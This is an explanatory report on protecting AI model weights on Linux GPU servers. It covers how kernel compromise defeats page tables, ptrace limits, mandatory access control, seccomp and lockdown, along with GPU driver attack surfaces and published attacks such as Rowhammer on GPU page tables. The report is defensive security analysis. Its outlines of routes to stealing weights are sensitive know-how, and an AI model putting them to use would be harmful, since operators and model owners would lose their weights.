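# GPU kernel drivers, Linux kernel exploits and the limits of software memory protection

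## What keeps one program from reading model weights in another's memory?

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. Companies run models on servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Most of these servers use the Linux operating system.

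The kernel is the core of Linux. It runs with the processor's full privileges, controls all of the memory and determines which program may read which part of it. One server usually runs many programs at once, such as the software that serves the model, monitoring tools, administrators' sessions and perhaps another customer's job. Their data sit in the same memory chips. The kernel maintains tables and checks that keep the data separate, but this protection ends when an attacker takes control of the kernel.

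Model weights need memory protection even if their files are encrypted on disk and in transit over a network. As elsiejang1 writes in the newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a computer has to decrypt data before it can work with them. The weights are therefore unencrypted for most of the time they are in use.

### From storage to GPU memory

A model's weights start out in one or more large files. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) calculate in *Breaking the Ice* that a model with 1.8 billion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, takes up about 3.6 GB. A model with several hundred billion parameters takes up several hundred gigabytes at the same precision. According to *RTP-LLM* (2026), Alibaba keeps all the weights files for its production service on an internal cloud storage system, which appears on each serving machine as an ordinary file system. An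 intruder on such a machine who has permission to open the files can get the weights without reading another program's memory.

Linux has two common ways to encrypt stored files. With dm-crypt, the kernel encrypts everything that programs write to a disk and decrypts everything they read from it, according to cryptsetup's *dm-crypt* page. The other, fscrypt, does the same for chosen directories. In both cases, once someone supplies a key, the kernel automatically decrypts the data for every program allowed to open the file. This protects the data if someone steals the disk, but it does little against an intruder on the running machine. Once the key is loaded, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, what protects the data from other users of the system is "only... the correctness of the kernel".

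An operator can also leave decryption to the serving software. With OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models on devices outside the data centre, the application decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory and loads it from there. The plaintext ends up in main memory either way. In NVIDIA's stricter design, the weights stay encrypted until a key server has verified the identity of the hardware and software. But NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* makes clear that any component that handles plaintext weights must still be inside the protected boundary.

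The weights then move from main memory to the GPU's own memory. The traditional method, which *InstantInfer* (2026) describes, reads one tensor (an array of weights) at a time from disk into main memory and then copies it to GPU memory. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, similarly maps the weights file into main memory by default, so that the file's contents appear at ordinary memory addresses, and then copies them to the GPU. On a server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, Kabakibo and colleagues found that this took between half a second and one second for small models and nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion parameters. Loading time rose in direct proportion to model size.

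The weights stay in main memory longer than those few seconds suggest. When Linux reads a file, it keeps the contents in the page cache, a store of recently used file data, until it needs the space for something else. The loads in the experiments were quick partly because the files were already in the cache from earlier use. Some operators also fill the cache on purpose. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a serving platform that loads weights into the page cache in advance so that a new copy of the model can start quickly, which means the plaintext may be in main memory before any program serves the model. Closing the file does not erase the plaintext. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel generally frees cached plaintext without wiping it, and fragments may be recoverable even after the key is gone. An administrator can make the kernel overwrite freed memory, but this slows the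 system somewhat.

Some loaders put tensors into GPU memory without first staging them in main memory. One of these, CoreWeave's Tensorizer, was the fastest of the three loaders that Kabakibo and colleagues compared. Skipping main memory removes one copy of the weights, but the copy in GPU memory lasts longest. The GPU needs it for every request, so it stays in place for as long as the model is in service, often days or weeks. *Tangram* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in GPU memory even after its serving program has shut down, which saves time if another request for the same model arrives soon.

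Training exposes the weights for even longer. They are created in GPU memory, change at every step, and remain there in plaintext for the whole run, which takes weeks or months for a large model. The training software also periodically saves copies to storage in case of a crash, and those copies usually pass through main memory on the way. An operator can encrypt the saved copies.

### Processes, page tables and the kernel

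A processor runs code in one of several modes, including kernel mode and user mode. Code in kernel mode may execute every instruction and reach all of the hardware. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks any instruction that would reconfigure memory or control a device directly. A program that wants to open a file or send data over the network has to make a system call. The processor then switches to kernel mode at a fixed entry point, the kernel checks the request and carries it out, and the program resumes in user mode.

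A process is a running program together with its memory. It uses virtual addresses, which are valid only within that process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, page tables "map virtual addresses as seen by the CPU into physical addresses". The kernel writes these tables in a hierarchy of up to five levels, mapping memory in blocks of usually 4,096 bytes, and the processor consults them whenever a program accesses memory.

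When a serving process holds model weights in memory, a second process on the same machine cannot read them because its own page tables contain no entry that leads to them. The second process can try any address, but an address without an entry causes a fault, and the kernel normally stops the program. The weights are stored unencrypted in the memory chips, so the protection depends on the second process having no address for them. The kernel can add an entry for them at any time, and does so legitimately when two processes agree to share memory or map the same file.

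Each process runs under a user account. The administrator account, root, may open any file, examine other users' processes and change most settings. Linux also divides root's powers into separate permissions, called capabilities, so that a program can hold one without the rest. Even a process that belongs to root runs in user mode and makes system calls like any other, and the kernel can refuse them.

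A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a private view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network. AI services usually run in containers, and Kabakibo and colleagues name four frameworks for serving models this way, including NVIDIA's Dynamo and Red Hat's llm-d. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, whereas each virtual machine runs its own.

The kernel can also load new code while it runs, in the form of kernel modules, which have the kernel's full privileges. Most drivers, including those for GPUs, are modules. A program reaches a driver through a device file, an entry in the file system that looks like a file but leads to the driver. Complicated devices need more than reading and writing, so Linux provides the ioctl system call, which lets a program send the driver a numbered command and usually the address of a block of data. The driver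 must interpret this data in kernel mode, although an unprivileged and possibly hostile program wrote it. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a tool for isolating containers, uses the term "attack surface" for all the ways a malicious program can interact with the rest of the system. Every ioctl command that a program can send is part of that surface.

### The software restrictions

Page tables provide the basic separation between processes' memory, but Linux deliberately allows exceptions for debugging. The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes a system call that lets one process examine and change another's memory. A special file, /proc/pid/mem, gives access to the same memory through ordinary file operations, and this access is subject to a ptrace permission check, according to the man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)*. Under the classic rules, the main condition is that both processes belong to the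 same user. An intruder whose code runs under the same account as the serving software may therefore be able to read the weights without exploiting any flaw.

Yama, an optional part of the kernel, limits these debugging interfaces. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page sets out four settings:

| Setting | Who may attach to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process of the same user, with some exceptions such as programs that started with extra privileges |
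| 1 | A process that started the target, directly or through its descendants, or one that the target has named |
| 2 | Only a process with the relevant capability, which root normally has |
| 3 | Nobody; an administrator cannot undo this on the running system |

Mandatory access control adds rules that the owner of a file cannot waive. The owner of a weights file can ordinarily let others read it, but under a mandatory policy the administrator can allow only the serving program to do so. SELinux and AppArmor, the best-known such systems, attach their checks to points in the kernel that the Linux kernel documentation describes in *Linux Security Module Usage*. Whoever compiles the kernel chooses which of these security modules to include, since they are not loadable kernel modules despite the name.

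System-call filters reduce the amount of kernel code a process can reach. With seccomp, the Linux filter mechanism, a process accepts a list of permitted calls and the kernel refuses the rest. The filter can examine a call's arguments but cannot follow pointers, so it can block an ioctl by its command number but cannot inspect data that the ioctl passes by pointer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that filtering "isn't a sandbox" and needs to be combined with other measures.

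The remaining restriction, kernel lockdown, applies to root. Without it, root could load any module, and so run any code in kernel mode, or open the device file /dev/mem and access physical memory directly. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown allows only modules with a valid signature, blocks access to /dev/mem and prevents root from configuring hardware to reach the kernel in several other ways. It has been available since Linux 5.4 and turns on automatically on many machines that start in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware checks the signature of the software it starts. Lockdown is meant to protect the kernel's own memory, and ptrace is not on the list of features it disables, so root can still attach a debugger to the serving process unless Yama or a mandatory policy prevents it.

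### Flaws in kernel code

All these restrictions depend on correct code, and the kernel is mostly written in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. An exploit is a method of using a bug to an attacker's advantage, and gVisor's documentation describes the most common form as one that uses bugs in the implementation of system calls. Most of the flaws described below fall into four classes.

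- In a use-after-free, the kernel releases a piece of memory but goes on using it through an old pointer. If an attacker manages to fill that memory with new data in the meantime, the kernel treats the attacker's data as its own.
- In an out-of-bounds write, the kernel writes past the end of the space set aside for some data and overwrites whatever lies next to it.
- A race condition arises when code assumes that two operations happen in a certain order and an attacker makes them overlap. gVisor's example is Dirty COW, in which a program used several threads (parallel strands of execution) to hit the wrong moment in the kernel's handling of a fresh page of memory, and so gained control over a page that belonged to the system.
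- A logic error is a mistake in the rules themselves, such as a missing permission check. No memory goes astray; the code does what its author wrote, and the author was wrong.

To exploit a kernel flaw, an attacker usually must first be able to run code on the machine, either as an ordinary user or inside a container. Privilege escalation is the step from that access to root or to control of the kernel.

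A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when someone uses or publishes it. Most flaws do get a fix, but a fix protects a machine only once the machine is running it. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and the moment a given machine runs it. People may keep installing old serving software long after newer versions are released. In three months of download figures for vLLM, Kabakibo and colleagues found about 1.3 million downloads of version 0.10, the newest in that comparison, and about 30,000 of version 0.3, which was released about a year and a half earlier. Downloads are only a rough guide to what runs in production, and an old vLLM does not imply an old kernel.

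### How an attacker gets a foothold

RAND, an American research institute, has catalogued ways to steal model weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 of them in nine categories. The categories include running unauthorised code, through known flaws or zero-days, and compromising existing credentials. Four routes stand out on an AI server.

The serving software may have a flaw. It is large and accepts requests over a network, often from strangers. The vLLM code that Kabakibo and colleagues examined had roughly 280,000 lines of Python. An attacker who takes over this program through a malformed request is already inside the process that loads the weights and may not need to escalate privileges.

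A malicious package can give an attacker the same foothold. At start-up vLLM imports PyTorch (the library that does most of the model's arithmetic), Transformers, tokenizer libraries and plug-ins, which in turn depend on many smaller packages by other people. All of this code runs with vLLM's privileges, including anything an attacker has slipped into a package that the operator installs.

An attacker who steals an account can do whatever its owner could, which may include acting as root if the owner is an administrator. If the owner is a researcher with limited access, the attacker may only be able to start jobs on a shared machine, and would still have to get past the kernel's restrictions to read the weights of other people's models.

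The fourth route requires no break-in, because the operator already allows the code to run. A cloud company that rents out GPUs lets customers run code of their choice, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may write programs and run them on the operator's own servers. In a well-configured system, this code runs in a container under a separate account, with no permission to open the weights file or attach to the serving process. But if the container shares a kernel with the model, one exploitable flaw in the system calls or drivers it can reach may be enough to bypass all of these restrictions.

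## Why does a kernel compromise undo software memory restrictions?

An operator who has set up separate accounts, a mandatory policy, containers and system-call filters has put several obstacles between an intruder and the weights. Each can stop an intruder who runs ordinary programs. If the intruder takes over the kernel, they all fail at once, for the following reasons:

1. Each software restriction on reading the weights consists of a check that kernel code makes, a record that the kernel keeps in its memory, or both.
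2. An attacker who controls the kernel can skip the check or change the record.
3. The weights sit unencrypted in memory that the kernel can reach.
4. An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore read the weights, however many restrictions the operator has set up.

In their 2025 conference paper *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues write that an attacker who can run arbitrary code in a present-day kernel can access any address in the kernel's range. This is possible because an address is only a number, so the attacker can make one up. The paper lists page tables and device control interfaces among the things the attacker can reach. A 64-bit Linux kernel also maps nearly all of the machine's main memory into its own address range, so the attacker can reach other processes' data too.

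### Checks and records

Before a Linux machine hibernates, which means saving its memory to disk and switching off, the kernel checks whether hibernation is available. *Linux's Bedtime Routine* (2024), a guide to the relevant source code, reproduces the short function that does this. It requires four conditions to hold, one of which is that lockdown does not forbid hibernation. In the copy of the kernel source that Android publishes, the lockdown level is stored in a single variable called kernel_locked_down. An attacker who runs code in the kernel can save memory to disk without calling the function, and one who can only write to kernel memory can reset the variable.

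Many of the kernel's security checks rely on the credentials it stores for each process, which include the number of the user the process belongs to. Root's number is zero. Metzger and colleagues sketch a two-line backdoor, hidden in a GPU driver's ioctl code on a relative of the FreeBSD operating system, that finds the calling process's credentials and sets the user number to zero. File permission checks and the ptrace check would still work correctly, but they would let the attacker through because they use the falsified credentials.

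A flaw in one restriction does much less damage than a kernel compromise. Mickaël Salaün made this point in a draft threat model for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself. Noack (2026) reviewed the draft on a kernel mailing list. If Landlock lacks a check for one kind of access, its other restrictions still hold. A flaw in the handling of credentials can remove all of a program's Landlock restrictions, and Noack recalled a bug, nicknamed Houdini, in code that dealt only with credentials. Even a flaw of this kind leaves ordinary file permissions and the other security modules in force, while control of the kernel removes those as well.

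The table applies the argument to each restriction. Its last three columns show what an attacker can do if they can read kernel memory at will, write to it at will, or run code in the kernel.

| Restriction | What enforces it | Kernel read | Kernel write | Kernel code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process memory | The processor, using page tables that the kernel writes | Reads the weights through the kernel's own map of memory | Adds an entry for the weights to another process's page tables | Copies the weights directly |
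| File permissions | A kernel check of the process's credentials | Reads whatever part of the file is in the page cache | Changes the user number to root's | Reads the file without the check |
| ptrace check and Yama | A kernel check of credentials and of the Yama setting | Has no need of ptrace | Changes the credentials or the setting | Skips the check |
| SELinux or AppArmor | Kernel checks against a policy in kernel memory | Reads the weights without opening the file | Changes the policy | Skips the checks |
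| seccomp or Landlock | Rules that the kernel attaches to a process | Leaves the rules in place | Removes the rules | Acts without making system calls |
| Container | Kernel records of what a process may see | Reads the memory of other containers | Gives the process the host's view | Acts outside any container |
| dm-crypt or fscrypt | A key in kernel memory | Reads the key and any cached plaintext | Gains access to the decrypted files through false credentials | Decrypts any file whose key is loaded |
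| Lockdown | Kernel checks of one variable | Leaves lockdown on | Resets the variable | Skips the checks |
| Separate GPU memory | The GPU, using page tables that the driver manages | Reads the driver's records and any GPU memory mapped for the processor | Alters the driver's records or its commands to the GPU | Changes the GPU's page tables |

The "Kernel read" column matters most for theft. An attacker who can read kernel memory but not change it can copy the weights from main memory without disabling any restriction.

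The "Kernel write" column has an exception. According to Ubuntu's *Kernel protections*, the kernel marks much of its fixed data, such as tables of function pointers, as read-only once the machine has started. The processor's memory-management unit then blocks any attempt to overwrite this data, and the kernel halts the machine. This defeats a common technique for taking control, but credentials and page tables stay writable because they have to change while the machine runs. An attacker who already runs kernel code can also remove the read-only marking, because it is stored in the kernel's page tables.

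A program can ask the kernel for "secret" memory, which the kernel removes from its own map of main memory. The system cannot hibernate while any program is using secret memory. A flaw that only lets an attacker read through the kernel's map does not reach this memory, but an attacker running kernel code can still find it through the page tables, which the kernel wrote.

Many kernel flaws initially give an attacker less than any of the three abilities in the table, for example a chance to overwrite a few bytes next to one object. The attacker then has to turn that into full control, and may fail or crash the machine.

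### Weights in GPU memory

The longest-lasting copy of the weights is in the GPU's own memory, and the kernel controls access to that too. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's cards. Each process that uses the GPU has its own GPU addresses, which a memory-management unit on the card translates using page tables in GPU memory. The kernel driver keeps the processes apart by allocating these tables and filling in the mappings. It also submits commands to the GPU and handles transfers to and from main memory.

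An attacker who controls the kernel can therefore use the driver's powers. To get the weights, the attacker can map the serving process's GPU memory into their own process or have the GPU copy the weights into main memory. The card has its own small processor that runs trusted firmware and manages the GPU's resources, but in ordinary operation this processor works with the driver and does not protect one customer's data from the driver.

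Lin and colleagues took control of a GPU's page tables from an ordinary user program with access to the GPU. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. After flipping bits in their own program's page tables, they could read and write all of the card's memory. They then extracted a language model's weights, as well as secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library.

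The attack worked on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. The researchers found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default. They did not attack the high-bandwidth memory common in data-centre GPUs, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer at the time. These limits do not apply to an attacker who already controls the kernel, because the driver can write to the page tables directly, without bit flips.

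When Metzger and colleagues moved a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs out of the kernel, they left management of the GPU's page tables in a separate, vetted kernel component. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the driver could have mapped any memory into a GPU process.

### Root and the kernel

On a typical server, an attacker who becomes root can already read the weights by opening the file or attaching a debugger. But root is distinct from the kernel. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who spent seven years getting lockdown into the kernel, wrote in 2020 that root is "a privileged user, but nevertheless a user".

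Root once had many ways to cross this boundary, as *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)* (Garrett, 2026) recounts. Besides loading modules, root could take direct control of an expansion card capable of direct memory access (reading and writing main memory without the processor's help) and have the card overwrite the kernel. GPUs are capable of direct memory access. *A free and open-source rootkit for Linux* (Alden, 2026) describes a current example of what a module can do. Its subject, Singularity, is a rootkit, which is software that keeps control of a machine for an intruder. Once installed as a module, Singularity can disable security features and let an outsider run code.

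Lockdown blocks unsigned modules and access through /dev/mem. According to the Linux man-pages, it also blocks direct access to the memory of expansion cards, changes to certain processor registers, replacement of the firmware tables that describe the hardware, and switching to an unsigned kernel without a restart. Garrett worked on lockdown to support Secure Boot, because verifying the kernel's signature at start-up achieves little if root can then alter the kernel.

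Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel, and confidentiality mode also stops root from using features that could reveal secrets in kernel memory. Garrett advised general-purpose Linux distributions to use only integrity mode. The kernel has no good way to mark which parts of its memory hold secrets, so confidentiality mode blocks access to all of it, which also disables useful tools for tracing and debugging. Ubuntu has used integrity mode since version 20.04. Integrity mode is a reasonable choice for most computers, but it does little to protect model weights, since a thief only needs to read them.

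Secure Boot also does not guarantee that lockdown is on. The man-pages describe lockdown as starting automatically with Secure Boot, but Nicolas Bouchinet recalled in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Secure Boot lock down*, that kernel developers decided in 2017 not to adopt this behaviour. Distributions have added it through their own patches, which can fail. The vulnerability entry *CVE-2025-1272* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that Fedora's kernels from version 6.12 left lockdown off without warning, so an attacker with root could load unsigned modules. It rates the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1272* notice adds that the company's supported products were unaffected because their kernels did not include the faulty change. Administrators can check the actual setting in /sys/kernel/security/lockdown.

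### What the kernel's developers count as a flaw

Until 2026, the Linux kernel's developers had no single document listing the boundaries they promise to defend. Willy Tarreau then wrote one, and it went into Linux 7.1. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote in the *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'* message that the hurry was because some of the people sending in bug reports might read it.

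The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* lists guarantees that matter directly for weights. By default, unprivileged users cannot access each other's memory or use ptrace on each other's processes. Users without special capabilities cannot alter the kernel's memory. A bug that breaks one of these guarantees is a vulnerability. The developers call a bug a weakness if an attacker can exploit it only after breaking another guarantee.

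Many paths from root to the kernel fall outside the definition. The developers do not treat any of the following as a vulnerability:

- anything that root does outside a container's separate user namespace, such as crashing the kernel by writing to a privileged device;
- actions by a user who already holds the capability they require, provided the user crosses no further boundary. The examples include CAP_SYS_MODULE, which covers loading modules, CAP_SYS_RAWIO, which covers direct access to hardware, and the very broad CAP_SYS_ADMIN;
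- problems from running modules that are not part of the kernel's own source tree, which people should report to the vendor instead. NVIDIA's data-centre driver is one of these modules.

An early draft, which Obenour (2026) discussed with Tarreau on a mailing list, gave "root can load modules" as an example of documented policy that nobody should report as a security bug. However, a user namespace can make a process root inside a container without giving it special power over the host. If such a process takes control of the host's kernel, it has crossed a boundary that the developers defend.

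In *The Linux IOCTL Census*, Bommarito (2026) measured how much kernel code this policy affects. He analysed the source of Linux 7.0 shortly before its release and found 337 source files that handle ioctl commands. Of these, 50 guard their ioctl code with a capability check of the kind that puts a path outside the threat model. Of the 1,298 permission checks he found across all the code he analysed, 512 tested for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Someone who holds that capability can therefore reach much code whose bugs the developers would fix as ordinary bugs.

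The kernel's developers also assume that the hardware works as specified, including the memory-management unit and the isolation of devices that can access main memory. Obenour objected that the makers of Chrome OS and Qubes OS worry about malicious USB devices. Tarreau replied that the kernel trusts the hardware it runs on and that the document describes this existing position. This trust is risky on a GPU server, as the last stage of Lin and colleagues' attack shows. After gaining control of the GPU's memory, they made the GPU corrupt data in main memory that NVIDIA's driver trusted, which gave them root on the whole machine. The IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access, was on but did not stop them because the GPU had permission to write to those data.

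Distributions may promise a stronger barrier between root and the kernel than the kernel's developers do. In the Fedora entry, for example, the lack of one counts as a serious flaw. Operators who rely on that barrier depend on the distribution to provide it. Without lockdown, it is safest to assume that an attacker with root also controls the kernel.

### Limits of the argument

If "kernel compromise" means the ability to read or write kernel memory at will, it undoes software memory restrictions almost by definition. Experts disagree about how often attackers gain that ability and whether anything outside the kernel can protect the weights. For example, the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, so controlling the host's kernel is not enough to read it.

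Metzger and colleagues add another qualification based on CHERI, a processor design in which pointers carry bounds and permissions and software cannot forge them. If every kernel pointer works this way, an attacker inside the kernel can use only the pointers that the compromised code already holds or can reach from there, and most user data stay out of reach. The protection is incomplete because ioctl code can still reach the calling process's credentials, call internal kernel functions and execute privileged instructions. It is also unavailable on today's AI servers. When they wrote, the only CHERI system with a working GPU driver was Arm's experimental Morello platform.

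The argument is also conditional. It describes what follows from a kernel compromise and gives no probability that one will happen. To get from there to the safety of the weights, one needs the chance that an attacker gains a foothold and the chance that the attacker, having done so, goes on to compromise the kernel. If an attacker who achieves both always reads the weights, then

P(weights stay unread) ≤ 1 − P(foothold) × P(kernel compromise given a foothold).

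Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of gaining a foothold on the machine over some period, and then a 0.5 chance of compromising the kernel. The chance of both is 0.05, so the probability that the weights stay unread is at most 0.95. Halving either number raises that limit to 0.975, so in this calculation keeping attackers off the machine helps as much as making the kernel harder to exploit.

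The result is an upper limit because attackers have other routes. Someone who steals the serving software's account may be able to read the weights without compromising the kernel. If such routes alone add 0.03 to the chance of theft, the limit falls to 0.92. But some attackers who control a kernel only want to mine cryptocurrency or never notice the model. If only four in five read the weights, the original limit rises from 0.95 to 0.96.

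Operators usually keep copies of the same weights on many servers, and a thief needs only one. If an operator has 20 servers, an attacker might have an independent 0.1 chance of a foothold on each and a 0.5 chance of a working kernel exploit. If the exploit's success were also independent on each server, the chance that the weights stay protected would be at most (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)²⁰, or about 0.36. In practice the servers probably run the same kernel, so an exploit that works on one is likely to work on all of them. If the attacker has a 0.5 chance of having an exploit that works on every server, and otherwise has none, the limit is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 0.56. With more servers, a foothold on at least one becomes almost certain, and the limit approaches 0.5, the chance that the attacker has no working exploit.

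## How much code does a GPU driver add to the kernel, and who can reach it?

An attacker's chance of compromising the kernel after gaining a foothold depends partly on how much kernel code they can reach. GPU servers run a large driver that most other servers lack, and every program that uses a GPU has to send commands to that driver. Serving programs, training jobs and cloud customers' experiments all do this from ordinary user accounts. Anyone allowed to use the GPU may therefore be able to reach a flaw in the code that handles these commands.

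### NVIDIA's kernel modules

NVIDIA's Linux driver has five kernel modules, according to its documentation. It also comes with libraries that run outside the kernel, including those for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs.

| Module | Function | Need on a compute server |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia | Starts the GPU, allocates its memory and handles most commands from programs | Essential |
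| nvidia-uvm | Manages memory that the processor and the GPU share | Essential for CUDA |
| nvidia-modeset | Controls displays | None for computing |
| nvidia-drm | Connects the driver to the Direct Rendering Manager, the Linux graphics subsystem | None for most computing |
| nvidia-peermem | Lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly | Useful for jobs that span several servers |

According to the *GPU Support* page for gVisor, a container isolation tool, PyTorch and language models run with access to only three kinds of device file. The nvidia module handles two of them, /dev/nvidiactl for the driver as a whole and a numbered file for each GPU. The nvidia-uvm module handles the third, /dev/nvidia-uvm. An administrator of a server without a monitor can usually leave out the two display modules.

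gVisor's design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) explains that a CUDA program can ask for "unified" memory, which both the processor and the GPU can use. If the GPU tries to access a block that is in main memory, a fault occurs and the nvidia-uvm module moves the block to the GPU. The same happens in the other direction. The module therefore has to track memory in two places while programs are using it.

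### What is open and what is closed

NVIDIA's driver is now only partly proprietary. NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its kernel modules in 2022, with driver release R515. At first it considered them ready for production only on data-centre GPUs of the Turing and Ampere generations. Tweakers' *Nvidia gaat standaard de opensourceversie van zijn Linux-gpu-drivers installeren* reported that, from release R560, the installer would choose the open modules by default if all the GPUs in the machine supported them.

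NVIDIA still offers a proprietary version of the modules for Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs, so an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, can run with either version. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open modules, as does NVIDIA's confidential computing feature on any GPU. According to Linuxiac's *Void Linux Switches Main NVIDIA Package to Open Kernel Modules*, GPUs from before Turing have to stay on the 580 series of the driver. An administrator can check the file /proc/driver/nvidia/version to see whether a machine is running the open or the proprietary modules.

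Two large parts remain closed: the user-space libraries, including CUDA, and the firmware for the card's small processor, which NVIDIA calls the GPU System Processor (GSP).

The technical blog threedots.ovh compared the two versions of the modules in 2022. The main compiled file of the proprietary nvidia module was 44 MB, and the open version was 6.3 MB. These sizes exaggerate the difference in code, because the proprietary file also contains firmware for other processors on the card. But the open module was also smaller because it relied on the GSP for much of the driver's work, whereas the proprietary module could run a GPU without it. The GSP firmware was a 39 MB file from which NVIDIA had removed the function names. About 10 MB of it was executable code, and most of the rest was data. By moving much of the driver onto the card, NVIDIA could publish everything that ran in the kernel and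 still keep much of the driver's logic secret.

Code on the GSP does not run with the kernel's privileges, so a flaw there does not immediately give an attacker control of the kernel. However, the GSP helps manage the memory that holds the weights, so an attacker who took over the GSP might be able to steal the weights without controlling the kernel.

### Has publication changed the risk?

NVIDIA expected that publishing the driver's source code would improve its security, because outsiders could review it. They can now read how the driver handles each command, whereas with the proprietary modules they had to reverse-engineer a compiled file in which NVIDIA had obfuscated the names. Attackers can read the source too, and a flaw they find may also exist in the proprietary modules, since NVIDIA builds both versions from the same code. An operator who stays with the proprietary version therefore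 gains little protection from its secrecy.

Secrecy also tends to delay skilled outsiders more than it stops them. In December 2026, Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* described a kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs that outsiders had built by reverse engineering.

NVIDIA's published code is less helpful to reviewers than the history of a normal open-source project. Each release is a snapshot of an internal codebase, and even an outsider's contribution may not appear as a separate change. Anyone can compare two snapshots and look for new checks, but it may be hard to tell which change fixed which flaw. NVIDIA announces flaws in batches, which came every three or four months when gVisor's developers wrote their design document. The developers complained that the announcements contained too little information to work out how many of the flaws gVisor could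 have blocked.

There is little evidence on whether publication has helped defenders or attackers more. Moving code to the GSP probably changed the risk to the kernel more than publication did, because it left less code running with kernel privileges.

### Lines of code

NVIDIA's first open release, in 2022, had roughly a million lines of source code. AMD's driver, which is part of the Linux source, had over four million that year. Root.cz's *AMDGPU s AMDKFD přesahují 6 miliónů řádků zdrojového kódu* gives 6,048,151 lines for AMD's driver in the first test version of Linux 7.0, in February 2026, about 15% of the whole kernel. A count that SoylentNews reposted in April gives 6,162,946 lines for Linux 7.1. ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin* puts the driver at about 16% of the 40.98 million lines in the first test version of Linux 7.3, or roughly 6.6 million.

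Most of these lines, about 4.4 million in Linux 7.0, are in automatically generated header files rather than program logic. Many of these headers list the registers (the control points of the hardware) for each AMD chip. According to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, such headers made up about a third of the changes in Linux 7.4, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, told people to ignore them. Without the generated headers, AMD's driver in Linux 7.0 had about 1.6 million lines, including comments and blank lines. NVIDIA's source also contains generated code, so even this figure allows only a rough comparison between the two drivers.

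Line counts would be a poor measure of risk even if everyone counted the same way. A list of register addresses contains no logic for an attacker to exploit. A server with one model of GPU never runs the code for other models, and display code is idle if there is no display. Some code runs only at startup, before an attacker can influence it. But a short function that mishandles data from an unprivileged program can be enough to give an attacker control of the kernel.

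Moving code to firmware also lowers the kernel's line count, although the code is still on the machine. The line count is less informative than which commands an unprivileged program can send and how the driver handles them.

### One command, from program to driver

Before a CUDA program can start work, it has to find out which GPUs are available. One command that it uses for this is GPU_GET_ATTACHED_IDS, which returns a table of the ID numbers of the attached GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *ctrl0000gpu.h*, a file in the driver's source. The command's own number is 0x201, as the listing of gVisor's code on pkg.go.dev shows. It travels through the system as follows:

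1. The program calls a CUDA library, which runs with the program's own privileges. The library opens /dev/nvidiactl, and the kernel checks the permissions on that file. By default, every user may open it.
2. The library prepares a block of memory with the number 0x201, a numeric handle for the driver object that the command concerns, and the address and size of a second block for the answer. It then makes an ioctl call with the general command RM_CONTROL and the address of the first block.
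3. The processor switches to kernel mode. Linux calls the ioctl function of the nvidia module, which copies the first block into kernel memory.
4. This function deals with a few commands itself. It passes most of them, including RM_CONTROL, to a part of the module called the resource manager.
5. The resource manager looks up the handle. By default it refuses objects that belong to another open copy of the device file, which keeps programs from using each other's objects. It then selects the code for command 0x201.
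6. That code produces the table of ID numbers, and the driver copies it to the address that the program supplied.

None of this requires root. A program can also skip the library and make the ioctl call itself, with arbitrary numbers and addresses. If the driver uses a size without checking it, it may write out of bounds. If one thread deletes an object while another is using it, the result may be a use-after-free.

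gVisor's design document calls RM_CONTROL "essentially another level of ioctls". A seccomp filter cannot read the memory that holds the command number, such as 0x201, so it must allow all control commands or none, and CUDA programs need some of them. gVisor can be more selective because it copies that memory and examines it before passing the command on.

Programs mostly use ioctl commands for setup, then read and write data, such as a model's weights, through memory that the driver has mapped for them. A program can also give the driver the address of some of its own ordinary memory for the GPU to use. The driver must keep that memory in place until the GPU has finished with it. If the driver releases the memory too early, the kernel may give it to another program while the GPU can still write there.

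### Counting the commands

gVisor's developers recorded the commands that a minimal CUDA program sent in 2023. At the top level, the program used 14 ioctl commands of the nvidia module. Behind one of these, RM_CONTROL, there are many more. In a proposed change to gVisor, which was still open in April 2026, ibondarenko1, in *nvproxy*, gave the number of control commands that gVisor recognises as 183.

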